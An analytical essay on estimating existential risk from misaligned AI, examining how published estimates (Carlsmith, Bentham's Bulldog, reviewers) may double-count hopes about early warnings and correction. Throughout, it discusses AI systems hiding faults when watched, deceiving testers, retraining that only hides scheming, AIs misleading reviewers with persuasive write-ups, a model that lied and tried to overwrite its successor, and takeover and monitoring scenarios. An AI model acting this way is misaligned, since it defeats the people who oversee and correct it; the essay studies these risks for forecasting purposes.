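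The pessimist's 0.8 for every hard world is useful as a first pass, but leaving it in the final estimate is a mistake. The IAEA lets analysts begin with deliberately cautious values to find which groups of components deserve closer study. Here the cautious value adds 0.054 to the risk, so the difference between visible and hidden problems is worth investigating.

### When the causes of failure also block correction

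A pessimist can reply that the visible worlds in the table are too hopeful, because people may see a problem clearly and still be unable to do anything about it. Carlsmith makes the strongest case for this. He argues that an adequate response to misaligned systems would probably have to deal with at least one of the factors that produced them: the technical difficulty of making systems safe, the strong incentives to deploy them anyway, and the number of people and organisations in a position to take the risk. He thinks it would be unsurprising if a society that couldn't overcome these factors before the failure also struggled to do so afterwards.

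Each of these can keep people from acting on a visible warning. If engineers don't know how to make a safe system, a recall leaves them without a safe replacement. If the model is profitable or gives a country a military advantage, its owners will look for reasons to keep it running. And if many companies can build such systems, all of them have to hold back. Carlsmith adds that safe methods may cost money or make a system less capable. Cautious developers would then fall behind, including those trying to use safe AI systems to defend against unsafe ones.

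If these arguments persuade an estimator that correction fails half the time in the visible worlds, the joint risk rises from 0.151 to 0.178. If the estimator becomes convinced that correction is as unlikely there as in the hidden worlds, P(U|M) is 0.8 in every hard world and the joint risk is 0.205. That figure was an error in the table, but it is correct here because the estimator has a reason to think that seeing the problem wouldn't help.

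How strongly the argument applies depends on what has to be corrected. Society can withdraw one dangerous model without knowing how to build a safe one, so technical difficulty does little to prevent a single recall. But if M covers every advanced system up to 2070, correction also requires stopping other companies from releasing similar systems and stopping the same company from trying again. Technical difficulty matters much more then, because the pressure to release another model continues as long as nobody can make a safe one. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, and he asks whether people could both correct the problem and prevent it from returning, so his argument fits the broader meaning of M.

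Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks catastrophe only requires alignment to be too hard to solve in the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and someone deploying one, even if it isn't extraordinarily hard. He expects that period to be chaotic. He imagines developers finding their system planning to kill everyone and retraining it until the plans are merely hidden, or a team releasing an unsafe system because a government has already deployed a copy in a riskier way.

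On Soares's account, poor judgement under pressure causes the failure and then prevents its correction, so conditioning should produce a high P(U|M). His retraining example also suggests that some visible problems will become hidden. If a third of the visible worlds in the table became hidden worlds, P(M) would rise from 0.275 to 0.325 and P(U|M) from 0.55 to 0.64, giving a joint risk of 0.209. Both factors rise for the same reason, without the estimator double-counting anything.

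Carlsmith, replying to Soares, finds the example of the competing government easy to imagine. But he expects a much bigger reaction if the head of an AI company saw a system's plans for killing everyone, and is less sure what would happen if the signs were subtler. He adds that some apparent incompetence could help, because people tend to distrust strange new technologies, and small accidents with nuclear power and self-driving cars have caused strong reactions.

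Overreaction could make correction more likely when people see a failure, but it can't help with a failure nobody notices. In the table, even perfect correction in worlds where the failure is visible would lower the joint risk only from 0.151 to 0.133. Soares and Carlsmith's disagreement about public reactions matters most if Soares is right that people would usually waste visible warnings, since that could raise the joint risk by as much as 0.054.

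### Telling the two cases apart

P(U|M) is an average over the different causes of alignment failure. For each cause, it combines how often the cause is present when alignment fails with how often correction fails when it is present. This gives a test for any proposed increase. **The increase is legitimate if the reason for it changes one of those two quantities from what the estimator had assumed. If it changes neither, the estimator is counting the reason twice.**

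The argument that companies are racing fails the test if the estimator has already assumed a fierce race in 80 percent of the worlds where alignment fails. Evidence that the race is fiercer than assumed passes the test, and so does evidence that racing companies ignore recall orders more often than the estimator thought. The objection that the premises are correlated fails whenever the figure is already conditional, because it doesn't identify a cause or an error in the estimate. A pessimist who argues that alignment is hard also needs to explain, as Carlsmith and Soares do, why the problem would stay hidden or why people who saw it would still fail to act.

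Dung and Mai similarly recommend that when researchers analyze how a safety technique could fail, they also consider how far other techniques could fail in the same way. Dung and Mai looked at only a sample of techniques and warn that their conclusions are tentative, but a list of specific shared failures is a better basis for an estimate than a general sense that everything is connected.

The test depends on the estimator remembering what went into the first number, so it is easier to apply if they write down the causes and their assumed effects before looking for reasons to adjust the result. Without that record, two people can look at the same 0.85 and disagree about whether it reflects a careful estimate of a bad situation or the same worry counted twice.

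## What hopeful evidence shows about each premise

An estimator can record hopes the same way as fears, listing for each hope the premise it supports, how it would reduce the risk, and how much of it would remain if alignment failed anyway. Iterative deployment needs such a record more than most hopes do because it could support both premises. Under this approach, developers release increasingly capable AI systems in steps, fix the faults found at each step, and give society time to adapt before the next one.

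### Releasing systems in steps

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence (an AI smarter than all of humanity together) would kill everyone if a company built it with anything like today's methods. In the discussion under *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, an online post about the book, an alignment researcher replies that companies already use AI systems for short coding tasks and will move them up to work lasting days and months, then to managing teams of other AI systems. If training fails to remove a tendency to pursue hidden goals, that tendency should grow with each generation of systems. People would then see larger and larger failures in ordinary use, even if laboratory tests missed them, well before any system could kill everyone. The researcher accepts that people might explain the failures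 away. In that case humanity would have missed many chances, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to get only one.

The engineers' part of this story is evidence for alignment. When users find a fault in one model, developers learn what to look for in the next, so the strong system at the end of the series is less likely to be misaligned. If M refers to that last system, the recall of an earlier model counts as prevention.

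Hopeful evidence about society's response mostly supports correction. Carlsmith prefers warnings to come early, because weak systems are easier to control and because researchers and governments then have longer to work out what the warnings mean. Laws and treaties take longer than a company's decision to recall a product, and a rapid rise in capability would leave less time for them. He also expects the world that faces power-seeking AI to be much better at detecting and resisting it than the world of 2021, partly because people will have AI tools of their own.

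Suppose that M happens, and a company deploys a strong misaligned system at the end of the series despite what the engineers learned. The institutions that grew up along the way still exist, but they have practised on the faults that the earlier steps exposed. How much that practice helps depends on whether the remaining fault resembles those.

### The flaws that get through

The following numbers are invented. Without gradual release, the strong system would certainly have one of 100 equally likely flaws. Of these, 80 are visible in ordinary testing and use. The other 20 are hidden because the system behaves well whenever anyone could catch it. Gradual release removes 90 percent of the visible flaws and 10 percent of the hidden ones, leaving 8 visible and 18 hidden. The chance of alignment failure falls from 100 to 26 percent.

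Suppose society's efforts after deployment have the same success rates. They correct about 7 of the 8 visible flaws and about 2 of the 18 hidden ones, so 17 of the 26 survive and P(U|M) is 65 percent. An estimator who overlooks the change in the mix of visible and hidden flaws would apply the 74 percent success rate from the original 100 flaws and expect only about 7 of the 26 to survive.

Gradual release greatly lowers the first factor but raises the second from 26 to 65 percent, because it removes the flaws that society would have found easiest to correct. This is the selection effect. Gradual release still reduces the number of flaws that survive correction from 26 in 100 to 17, but an estimator who assumes the original mix of flaws would believe it had reduced the number to 7.

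The table varies the success rates.

| Flaws caught before deployment (visible, hidden) | Flaws caught after deployment (visible, hidden) | Flaws left at deployment | Flaws that survive correction | P(U\|M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90%, 10% | 100 | 26.0 | 26% |
| 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 26 | 17.0 | 65% |
| 99%, 10% | 99%, 10% | 18.8 | 16.2 | 86% |
| 90%, 20% | 90%, 20% | 24 | 13.6 | 57% |
| 90%, 10% | 90%, 50% | 26 | 9.8 | 38% |

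Catching 99 percent of the visible flaws instead of 90 lowers the chance of alignment failure by more than a quarter but hardly changes the joint risk. Catching 20 percent of the hidden flaws instead of 10 looks like a smaller achievement but lowers the joint risk four times as much. Two participants in the discussion under *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* disagree over a closely related point. One would be more hopeful if today's models scored close to zero on tests for lying, deleting users' code and similar faults. The other worries that researchers who try to drive these failure rates to zero will treat every drop as progress.

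The Bumpers approach, a plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, shows how the filter could work in practice. Developers would repeatedly test and repair a system until it appears well aligned, release it under continued monitoring, and go back to repairing it if the monitoring turned up substantial warning signs. The hope is that after a fairly small number of rounds nobody observes warning signs any more. Any flaws left then would be ones the tests didn't reveal. Monitoring for the same signs would catch few of them, as in the second row of the table, so monitoring is useful to the extent that it looks for different signs.

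The last row shows what a different kind of check could do. Such a check may exist, because a system that seeks power has to act in the world, and Carlsmith points out that developing technology or manufacturing goods can require infrastructure that people would notice. But he also thinks that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for a long time after release, until some disruption made misbehaving worth the risk. Society would then have nothing to notice until late, and 50 percent would be far too optimistic.

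Selection can also support optimism. Reviewing Carlsmith's work in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argues that people would try very hard to stop an AI with fundamentally bad objectives and would probably succeed. The AIs that do take over would then mostly have goals that are only slightly wrong, such as maximising GDP and neglecting opera, and the outcome might not be a catastrophe. Carlsmith replies that this assumes people could stop an AI whenever they really wanted to. He thinks that in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity, people wanted to prevent it and couldn't. The 26 flaws support him to the extent that the surviving ones survived because they were hard to see, since such flaws can be as harmful as any other.

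### Whether lessons carry over to stronger systems

The example depends on weaker systems having the same flaws as the strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this assumption in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book. They divide AI development into the time before an AI could kill everyone if it chose to and the time after. Researchers can safely run tests only in the earlier period, but alignment has to hold in the later one. They imagine testing whether a co-worker, Bob, would make a good dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob's good behaviour would prove little, because the townspeople could still beat him up or deny him the job, and the town wouldn't present temptations like ordering an army to intimidate parliament.

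Researchers might get around this by convincing a weaker AI that it has a real chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a test would only cover AIs dumb enough to be fooled. If AIs then design their own successors, applying what researchers learned from earlier AIs will also depend on an untested theory of how minds change as they improve. A long run of successes doesn't remove the worry. Newtonian mechanics predicted almost everything people could measure, and small anomalies such as a drift in Mercury's orbit were the only hints that it would fail at very high speeds.

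If they are right, some flaws exist only in systems strong enough to win. Suppose there are 10 of these in addition to the 100, and neither gradual release nor later correction removes any. Then 36 flaws reach deployment, 27 survive correction, and P(U|M) rises from 65 to 75 percent.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) says Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect such a sharp break. He suggests they may think machine intelligence will jump at some threshold, as human intelligence pulled far ahead of chimpanzee intelligence once brains grew several times larger. He considers such a jump far from certain, and without one he thinks developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

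The philosopher William MacAskill describes a similar chain. He thinks the right question is whether humans can align or control an AI slightly below human level, then whether humans and that AI together can manage one at human level, and so on upwards. The post *I enjoyed most of IABIED* makes the related point that researchers may have far more experience with capable AI by the time anyone builds a superintelligence than they have now, and complains that the book hardly discusses why this wouldn't matter.

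Yudkowsky's side has an answer that doesn't depend on a jump. One participant in the discussion under *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* argues that if failure kills the observer on only one side of a gap, crossing it slowly still means relying on lessons from the safe side. Another replies that the two sides could be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The alignment researcher denies that there is any single crossing, since developers would keep generalising from all the models so far to the next one. The researcher also doubts that a model would develop secret goals, care only about ruling the world, and then wait for a later generation to act.

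A critic finds it quite plausible that an AI would wait to reveal its goals, since doing so too early would be an obvious mistake. But another participant concedes that an AI with a 10 percent chance of success might try anyway if it expected stronger AIs to arrive soon and take its place. Such an attempt would probably fail in public, and developers could learn from it.

Gradual progress gives some reason for optimism, because it makes the step from an AI that can't take over to one that can about as small as the steps before it. If alignment methods have kept working through many steps of that size, they are more likely to work through one more. The best reason to expect this step to be different is that what an AI stands to gain changes once it can take over. In the discussion of *contra collier on iabied*, Collier, a critic of the book, claims only that gradual progress *might* keep us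 safe, and suspects that the real disagreement is over whether it gives humanity more than one chance.

All of these replies are reasons to think that the first AI able to take over will be aligned. None of them helps if it is misaligned, because an AI that can defeat every attempt to stop it cannot, by definition, be corrected. An estimator persuaded by Kraus and MacAskill should therefore lower P(M), and should lower P(U|M) only for misaligned systems that are dangerous but can still be stopped.

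### Failures that people can see

Garfinkel's 2020 argument about early warnings also bears mostly on alignment. It requires people to notice the problem, hold back and find a solution before anyone deploys a powerful misaligned system. If someone does deploy one, at least one of these steps has failed. Carlsmith replies that noticing a problem doesn't solve it, that more capable systems will show fewer failures, and that some people will press on regardless. These are different ways for the steps to fail, and they leave society in different positions afterwards.

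The fixes themselves may be the problem. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies with NASA after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. Engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line. Six of the seven Apollo missions that later set out to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers can't yet trace faults this way, so they retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares's example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after high-profile cases in which it led to psychosis and suicide. If retraining only hides a fault, people will believe they have fixed it, which will also slow correction.

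Carlsmith warns that when more capable systems misbehave less, people may wrongly conclude that they have solved the earlier problems, or that those problems arose only because the systems were stupid. He adds that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short even if AI progress is gradual. An AI that understands why power would be useful may soon understand how to avoid getting caught, because the two insights are so similar.

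A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence of repair in a stronger system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a repaired system passes a set of tests 90 percent of the time. A system that still has the fault passes 10 percent of the time if it is too weak to hide the fault, and 60 percent if it can hide it. An estimator who starts at even odds and sees the weak system pass should be 90 percent confident in the repair, because the likelihood ratio is 9. For the stronger system, the ratio is 1.5, so the same result justifies only 60 percent confidence.

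If people see the problem clearly and release the system anyway, correction is easier in one way, because nobody has to discover the fault. But the pressures that led to the release will probably still be there.

How people respond to shocks is a broad question about the world, and the examples are mixed. Yudkowsky and Soares cite research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The world didn't ban the riskiest of these experiments, even though a laboratory leak may have started the COVID pandemic. Kraus doubts that anyone can establish a claim as broad as humanity being bad at responding to shocks without writing another book about it. He expects job losses, scams and other disruptions to alarm the public about AI long before superintelligence.

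Aschenbrenner thinks that society is, if anything, far too cautious about new technology. Officials suspended the Johnson & Johnson COVID vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a new variant was spreading, and in 2020 no country ran trials that deliberately infected volunteers, though such trials could have delivered vaccines months sooner. Carlsmith finds the point helpful but cites virus research as a counterexample. In his report, he notes that people have largely avoided human cloning and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. Caution seems to vary widely between technologies, so a general belief that society is cautious, or careless, should move P(U|M) only a little.

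Preparation may be a better guide to how governments would respond to an AI disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and had found an excuse. They suspect that people could likewise draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a weak AI. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping to make a weapon, companies might conclude that models need to be smarter to spot the trick. An estimator can check today whether governments already have plans for restricting dangerous AI. Plans that officials could use in any kind of failure would keep much of their value after alignment had failed.

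By August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares could list several early failures, including a model that lied and tried to overwrite its successor. They thought the world had shown little concern, a judgement they made before the incidents of 2026.

### Help from other AI systems

Aschenbrenner expects a misaligned AI to appear in a world already full of other capable AIs, which would keep it in check. He compares this to how competition restrains powerful agents that don't share everyone's goals, such as Amazon or the Chinese government. Specialised AIs would defend computer networks against the rogue system, and armies could order their own AIs to fight it. If necessary, the US Navy could intercept shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy the data centres the system runs on.

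All this would help correction. But Aschenbrenner also expects advanced AIs to help researchers align the dangerous ones, which would make alignment failure less likely in the first place. This help therefore supports both premises.

In his replies, Carlsmith gives a reason the helper AIs might fail together with the system they are supposed to stop. If nobody has worked out how to align AIs that plan and understand their situation, everyone who builds such AIs is probably building misaligned ones. Ordering one of them to fight another would not avoid the problem, because its owners would have to control how it uses its opportunities, which is close to aligning it. They would also have a reason to give it more resources and freedom to help it win. Even a partial solution might not be enough if it only worked on weak systems.

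Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers know how to align advanced AI in 60 percent of worlds. In those worlds a careless company still deploys a misaligned system 20 percent of the time, and aligned helpers fail to stop it 10 percent of the time. In the other worlds someone deploys a misaligned system 80 percent of the time, and the helpers, which are also misaligned, fail 70 percent of the time. The probability that a misaligned system is deployed, P(M), is then 0.44. Aligned helpers are available in 60 percent of all worlds but in only 27 percent of those where alignment fails, so the probability that correction also fails, P(U|M), is 0.54 and the joint risk is 0.24. Someone who assumed that aligned helpers were still available 60 percent of the time after alignment failed would put P(U|M) at 0.34 and the joint risk at 0.15.

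Aschenbrenner objects that it would take an extraordinary coincidence for many different AIs to fail in the same way and then work together to deceive us. Carlsmith agrees that they might not work together. He expects complicated bargaining and trade between humans and moderately powerful misaligned AIs, which he finds somewhat comforting. But humans could lose even if the AIs don't conspire. He imagines a world run by powerful AIs that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They compete fiercely and none dominates, yet humans can no longer compete with any of them, much as chimpanzees have no say in rivalries between nations.

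Yudkowsky and Soares object to having several superintelligences police one another. They argue that people would get only one try at making such a scheme work, and that it would have to succeed even though nobody knows how to make any of the AIs care about humans.

If alignment fails, the safeguards most likely to remain useful are those that didn't depend on solving it, such as Aschenbrenner's specialised defence programs and physical control over chips. Kraus suggests using cheap language models to read a stronger AI's memories, messages and other output for signs of malice. He thinks alignment wouldn't have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. Carlsmith sees such tools mostly as a temporary fix, since AIs that can plan may be better at science, strategy and persuasion than tools that can't. He adds that a misaligned AI, once trained, could be dangerous with only a small share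 of the world's computing power, and could buy or steal more, or persuade people to provide it.

People would also have to judge the helpers' work. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humans can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. An AI reviewer could do some of the checking, but Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs sometimes write up their work so persuasively that the reviewer believes they accomplished something they hadn't. Such mistakes could lead people to deploy a misaligned system and, after deployment, to trust a bad fix.

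In Aschenbrenner's hopeful scenario, a rogue AI frightens the world, people shut it down, and governments stop the development of similar systems while less dangerous AIs help researchers solve alignment. Carlsmith agrees that early, weaker systems could be a key part of how things go well. But the rogue AI would have to be alarming enough for the whole world to halt a very profitable industry, and still too weak to win. He suspects that few systems would meet both conditions.

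## Where early warnings enter published risk estimates

Carlsmith doubts that one rogue AI would scare the world into stopping, but he expects smaller scares to help. He explains that he lowered three of the six probabilities behind his 5 percent estimate partly because he hopes people will notice faults and respond to them.

### Carlsmith's reasons for premises 3 to 5

Premise 3 is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith gives it a 40 percent probability. He thinks that training hard against any power-seeking people can observe may be quite effective, provided they keep reasonable control over what the system can do after release. He also doubts that a dangerous system would look attractive to deploy. Ordinary tests should expose many of its faults unless it deceives its testers. To do that, it would have to care about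 being deployed and gain enough from the deception, and people will probably be looking out for it. Public backlash, regulation, legal liability and fear for their own safety should also put decision-makers off a system they aren't sure about.

Premise 4 is that some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith gives it 65 percent and offers three reasons why it might be false. He expects "a good number of warning shots" before failures on this scale, so the premise requires people to respond badly to them. The systems' goals may also be too short-term, or their abilities too limited, for them to do that much harm. And companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid losing trillions of dollars.

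Carlsmith gives 40 percent to premise 5, that the power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone. He notes that a trillion dollars of damage is well short of the loss of all human power, especially if AI improves slowly. He thinks the world might respond effectively after that much damage, but finds this "far from certain".

| Premise | Chance it is false | Hopes behind that figure | What has already gone wrong by then |
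|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Unsafe systems are easier to build and look attractive | 60% | Tests expose faults; people watch for deception; backlash, regulation and liability deter release | Nothing yet |
| 4. Deployed systems cause over $1 trillion of damage | 35% | People respond to warning shots; systems have limited goals and abilities; market pressure and regulation deter costly mistakes | Testing and deterrence have left unsafe systems attractive to deploy |
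| 5. The damage grows into permanent disempowerment | 60% | The remaining distance is large; the world reacts | People have failed to respond adequately to earlier warnings |

Regulation appears under premises 3 and 4, and the hope that people will react to visible failures appears under premises 3, 4 and 5. This would be double-counting only if Carlsmith judged premises 4 and 5 without taking into account that this hope had already failed under the earlier premises.

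Carlsmith's wording suggests that he avoided the crudest form of double-counting. He raises the probability of premise 4 to account for the premises before it, says that a world with a trillion dollars of damage is "looking dire", and warns readers against updating too little.

He gives only the adjusted figure, though, which is a 60 percent chance that humanity recovers after premise 4. To check it, a reader would need to know what chance he would have given the same recovery in a world that had responded well to every earlier warning. The adjustment was large if that chance was 90 percent, but almost nothing if it was 65 percent.

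His shorter, three-premise version gives a matching total, but this is weak evidence that he adjusted enough, because he says he tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions. He also doubts that the exercise did much to remove bias.

How much to adjust depends on why the warnings failed. If the systems hid their faults, a trillion-dollar disaster could be the first real warning anyone gets, and people might react strongly. If people had already ignored plenty of warnings, that would be evidence that they might respond poorly to the disaster too. Carlsmith's first reason for doubting premise 4 assumes that warnings will come. If premise 4 is true anyway, his expectations suggest that people ignored the warnings, which gives less reason to hope that premise 5 is false.

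A trillion dollars of damage may also alarm fewer people than one would expect. Carlsmith cites for comparison an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. The total in premise 4 is the combined damage from all misaligned systems, so it could build up through many modest losses over several years, none shocking enough to force a change.

A more general hope may also enter the estimate repeatedly. Carlsmith has a background sense that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong, and says he tried to "hazily" include this doubt in his probabilities, but doesn't say which ones. The doubt should shrink as more of the story is assumed to be true. Premise 5 already assumes that advanced systems exist, that unsafe ones were easier to build and that they have done a trillion dollars of damage, which leaves little reason to discount it because such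 stories are usually wrong. If an estimator cut the probability of each of the six premises by a tenth because of this doubt, the total would fall by nearly half.

### How much the total could change

As an illustration, suppose that Carlsmith adjusted too little, and that the right figures were 80 percent for premise 4 and 55 percent for premise 5. These two numbers are invented, and the other four stay as he gave them:

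0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 0.087

The estimate rises from about 5 percent to about 9, a change no larger than the swings in Carlsmith's own estimate from one mood to the next. But mood can raise or lower the estimate, while adjusting too little for failed warnings always makes it too low.

### Reviewers who noticed the warnings

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought that much of the optimism about AI risk is either based on warning shots or correlated with them. He thought there were many ways to end up without suitable warning shots, and he expected society to respond poorly. He gave premise 4 a probability of 90 percent and premise 5 95 percent.

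Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. In the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he explained that he was more pessimistic than the product of the stages because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Warnings alone can't explain the gap, because even if he had been certain of premises 4, 5 and 6, his first three figures would have kept the total at 52 percent. The rest must come from higher probabilities for the earlier premises or from catastrophes that happen by some other route. Either is a reasonable basis for a higher total, but if an estimator doesn't say which one applies, it is hard for others to tell whether a correlation has been counted twice.

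Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, suggested a more practical remedy, which was for Carlsmith to make warning shots an explicit variable. The table below uses Carlsmith's numbers to show the effect, starting from 1,000 worlds where premises 1 and 2 are true. The split between worlds is invented. In half of the worlds, warnings appear and people act on them. Premise 3 comes true in 20 percent of those worlds and 60 percent of the others. The corresponding figures are 40 and 90 percent for premise 4, and 20 and 60 percent for premise 5. The warnings are the only link between the premises.

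| Worlds in which... | Warnings work | Warnings don't work | Total | Share of the row above | Share if the estimator never revises the chance that warnings work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| premises 1 and 2 are true | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | | |
| premise 3 is also true | 100 | 300 | 400 | 40% | 40% |
| premise 4 is also true | 40 | 270 | 310 | 78% | 65% |
| premise 5 is also true | 8 | 162 | 170 | 55% | 40% |

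The invented numbers were chosen so that the last column matches Carlsmith's figures. An estimator who held these views and kept the chance of working warnings at 50 percent throughout would give his 40, 65 and 40 percent for premises 3, 4 and 5. But that chance should fall to 25 percent once premise 3 is assumed true, and to 13 percent once premise 4 is too. With this correction, and Carlsmith's probabilities for the other premises unchanged, the total risk is 8.4 percent.

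This doesn't prove that Carlsmith made the mistake, because someone who adjusted properly but started with a more hopeful view of how institutions behave could give the same three numbers. Under Nanda's proposal, the estimator would have to state the chance of working warnings at each premise, so a reader could tell the two cases apart.

One anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, applied nearly all of this hope to premise 4. The reviewer gave that premise only 10 percent, out of optimism that warning shots and the reactions to them would prevent very damaging failures. The reviewer also thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading, because far more people are in a position to emit carbon than to build advanced AI. If that is right, governments have fewer organisations to persuade or restrain after a warning, and climate change is a poor guide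 to how often people ignore warnings.

Yet the same reviewer gave premise 5 a probability of 90 percent. Whatever the reviewer's reasons, we should expect a high figure from someone who relies mainly on warnings and conditions correctly, because the warnings have already failed in any world where a trillion dollars of damage has happened. The reviewer's numbers multiply to 2.3 percent. With Carlsmith's 40 percent for premise 5, they would have come to 1 percent. A very hopeful estimate can therefore be free of double-counting, and critics of this one would do better to question the reviewer's 10 percent for premise 4.

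Other reviewers worried about the number of steps as well as their content. Garfinkel's figures multiply to 0.4 percent, which surprised him because he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. He was sympathetic to the idea that the long chain of steps had lowered his answer, and Carlsmith agreed in reply. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each added step lowers the estimate a little, even if it has nothing to do with the steps before it. In another commenter's absurd example, adding ten conditions such as "the universe hasn't collapsed", each at 99 percent, lowers the estimate by about a tenth.

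That bias differs from double-counting optimism, which merging steps does less to correct. An estimator who merges premises 4 and 5 still has to judge how well society would respond after alignment has failed. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith warned that an estimator who doesn't split a claim into steps may overlook how many separate things have to happen for it to be true.

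### The five stages of Bentham's Bulldog

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk at 2.6 percent in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He lists five ways humanity could avoid catastrophe and gives each a probability that is meant to be conditional on the others having failed.

| Way of avoiding catastrophe | Chance it works | Chance of catastrophe remaining |
|---|---|---|
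| 1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| 2. Training of the present kind makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| 3. More sophisticated alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| 4. Near misses lead people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| 5. The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Stages 2 and 3 are about alignment, and stage 4 is about how society responds. All three rely partly on people being able to tell what an AI is thinking or doing. For stage 2, the blogger argues that if present training produced dangerous goals, thoughts of takeover would already appear in the reasoning that AI models write out before answering. For stage 3, he again lists reading that reasoning, along with interpretability (methods for studying what happens inside a model) and honeypots, which are staged situations where an AI believes it has a real chance to misbehave.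 For stage 4, his examples of a near miss include an AI trying to take over inside a honeypot and researchers discovering through interpretability that an AI wants to kill everyone.

Stage 4 matters only if stage 3 has failed. The tools may have missed the problem, in which case they are unlikely to supply the near miss. Or they may have revealed a problem nobody could fix, in which case a near miss is likely and the 60 percent depends on whether governments act. The blogger doesn't say how likely each case is, so we can't tell how far to lower the 60 percent.

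He also has a reason for stage 4 that doesn't depend on these tools. He argues that an AI able to take over the world must come after weaker ones with broadly similar desires, and that it would be very surprising if none of them did anything alarming first. The failure of alignment methods does little to weaken this argument, so it can be counted in full at stage 4, as long as the weaker systems are willing to act.

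The clearest double-counting is at stage 3. Harms points out that the blogger's reasons for optimism there include directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and penalises bad. But stage 3 assumes that this has already failed. Harms warns that anyone reasoning in stages has to exclude such evidence or commit "the sin of reasoning that is double counting". He also asks what people would gain by catching an AI in a scheme if more training only hid the scheming. They might become too frightened to build such systems, or they might shut the AI down, but the first possibility belongs to stage 1 and the second to stage 4.

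Harms suggests merging the two alignment stages, which together give a 91 percent chance of success. This leaves the total unchanged but makes it easier to see how much the blogger is claiming. His estimate assumes that someone will find working methods in time and that every developer that matters will adopt them, even if they make AI slower or more expensive. Few people would give that a 91 percent chance without stopping to think, although the two separate estimates of 70 percent look modest.

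A commenter called 1a3orn pointed out a weakness in Harms's criticism under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the copy of Harms's essay on the forum LessWrong. Harms's case against stage 2 criticised one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. According to 1a3orn, the blogger was using the technique's name as shorthand for the best current methods, which go well beyond it. Harms conceded that, if so, much of his argument against stage 2 might fail. Another commenter doubted that the blogger used the term so consistently.

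However, this defence of stage 2 makes stage 3 harder to defend. If "present training" covers the best methods in use, all of those methods have failed by the time stage 3 matters. The 70 percent for stage 3 then has to come from methods nobody uses yet, but several that the blogger cites, such as training AIs in many different environments, refine what developers already do. If "present training" covers only the older technique, more methods remain for stage 3, but 70 percent looks high for stage 2.

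His stronger candidate for stage 3 is AI systems that help with alignment research, because that help would be new. Harms replies that people couldn't trust a misaligned assistant's work and would need some way to verify it. Harms compares alignment to banking software, where checking 90 percent of an untrusted contractor's code doesn't make the money safe.

Harms is most dismissive of stage 4. He says the blogger needs an AI strong enough to count as a superintelligence but weak enough to catch, since a shutdown before anyone has built one belongs to stage 1. He adds that the AI must then be frightening, and people must notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Using the blogger's arithmetic, he calculates that if each of these five steps has an 80 percent chance, the chance that all of them happen is about one in three.

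The same caution applies to Harms's calculation. People who have noticed a frightening AI and united against it are more likely than average to win, and people who have just won are more likely than average to support a ban. Harms's figure of 80 percent for each of the five steps is therefore too low for the later ones, unless he has a reason to think each remains that difficult after the previous one succeeds. He is using the blogger's method against him, and that method can understate the chance of a rescue as well as the chance of a catastrophe.

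The blogger's main precedent is the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, after which, he says, people shut nuclear power down even though its risks were very low. Harms replies that the disaster did not close the world's reactors and that countries are still building new ones. He thinks that if an AI helped to make a biological weapon, governments would more likely stop private research, pour money into their own projects and race one another for an advantage, so the warning could raise the risk. They also disagree about what it would take to alarm people. The blogger told Harms that the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise, might be enough. Harms is already alarmed by current systems and doubts that some of the industry's investors ever will be.

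Harms also objects to a move that resembles Carlsmith's general scepticism. The blogger defends his total partly by taking "the outside view on each step", judging each stage by a general sense of how uncertain such things are. Harms shows the problem by applying the same method to survival. Someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99 percent feels reasonable for a year they know nothing about, will conclude that catastrophe has a 63 percent chance. General uncertainty about the future is a single consideration, and applying it at every stage counts it once for every stage.

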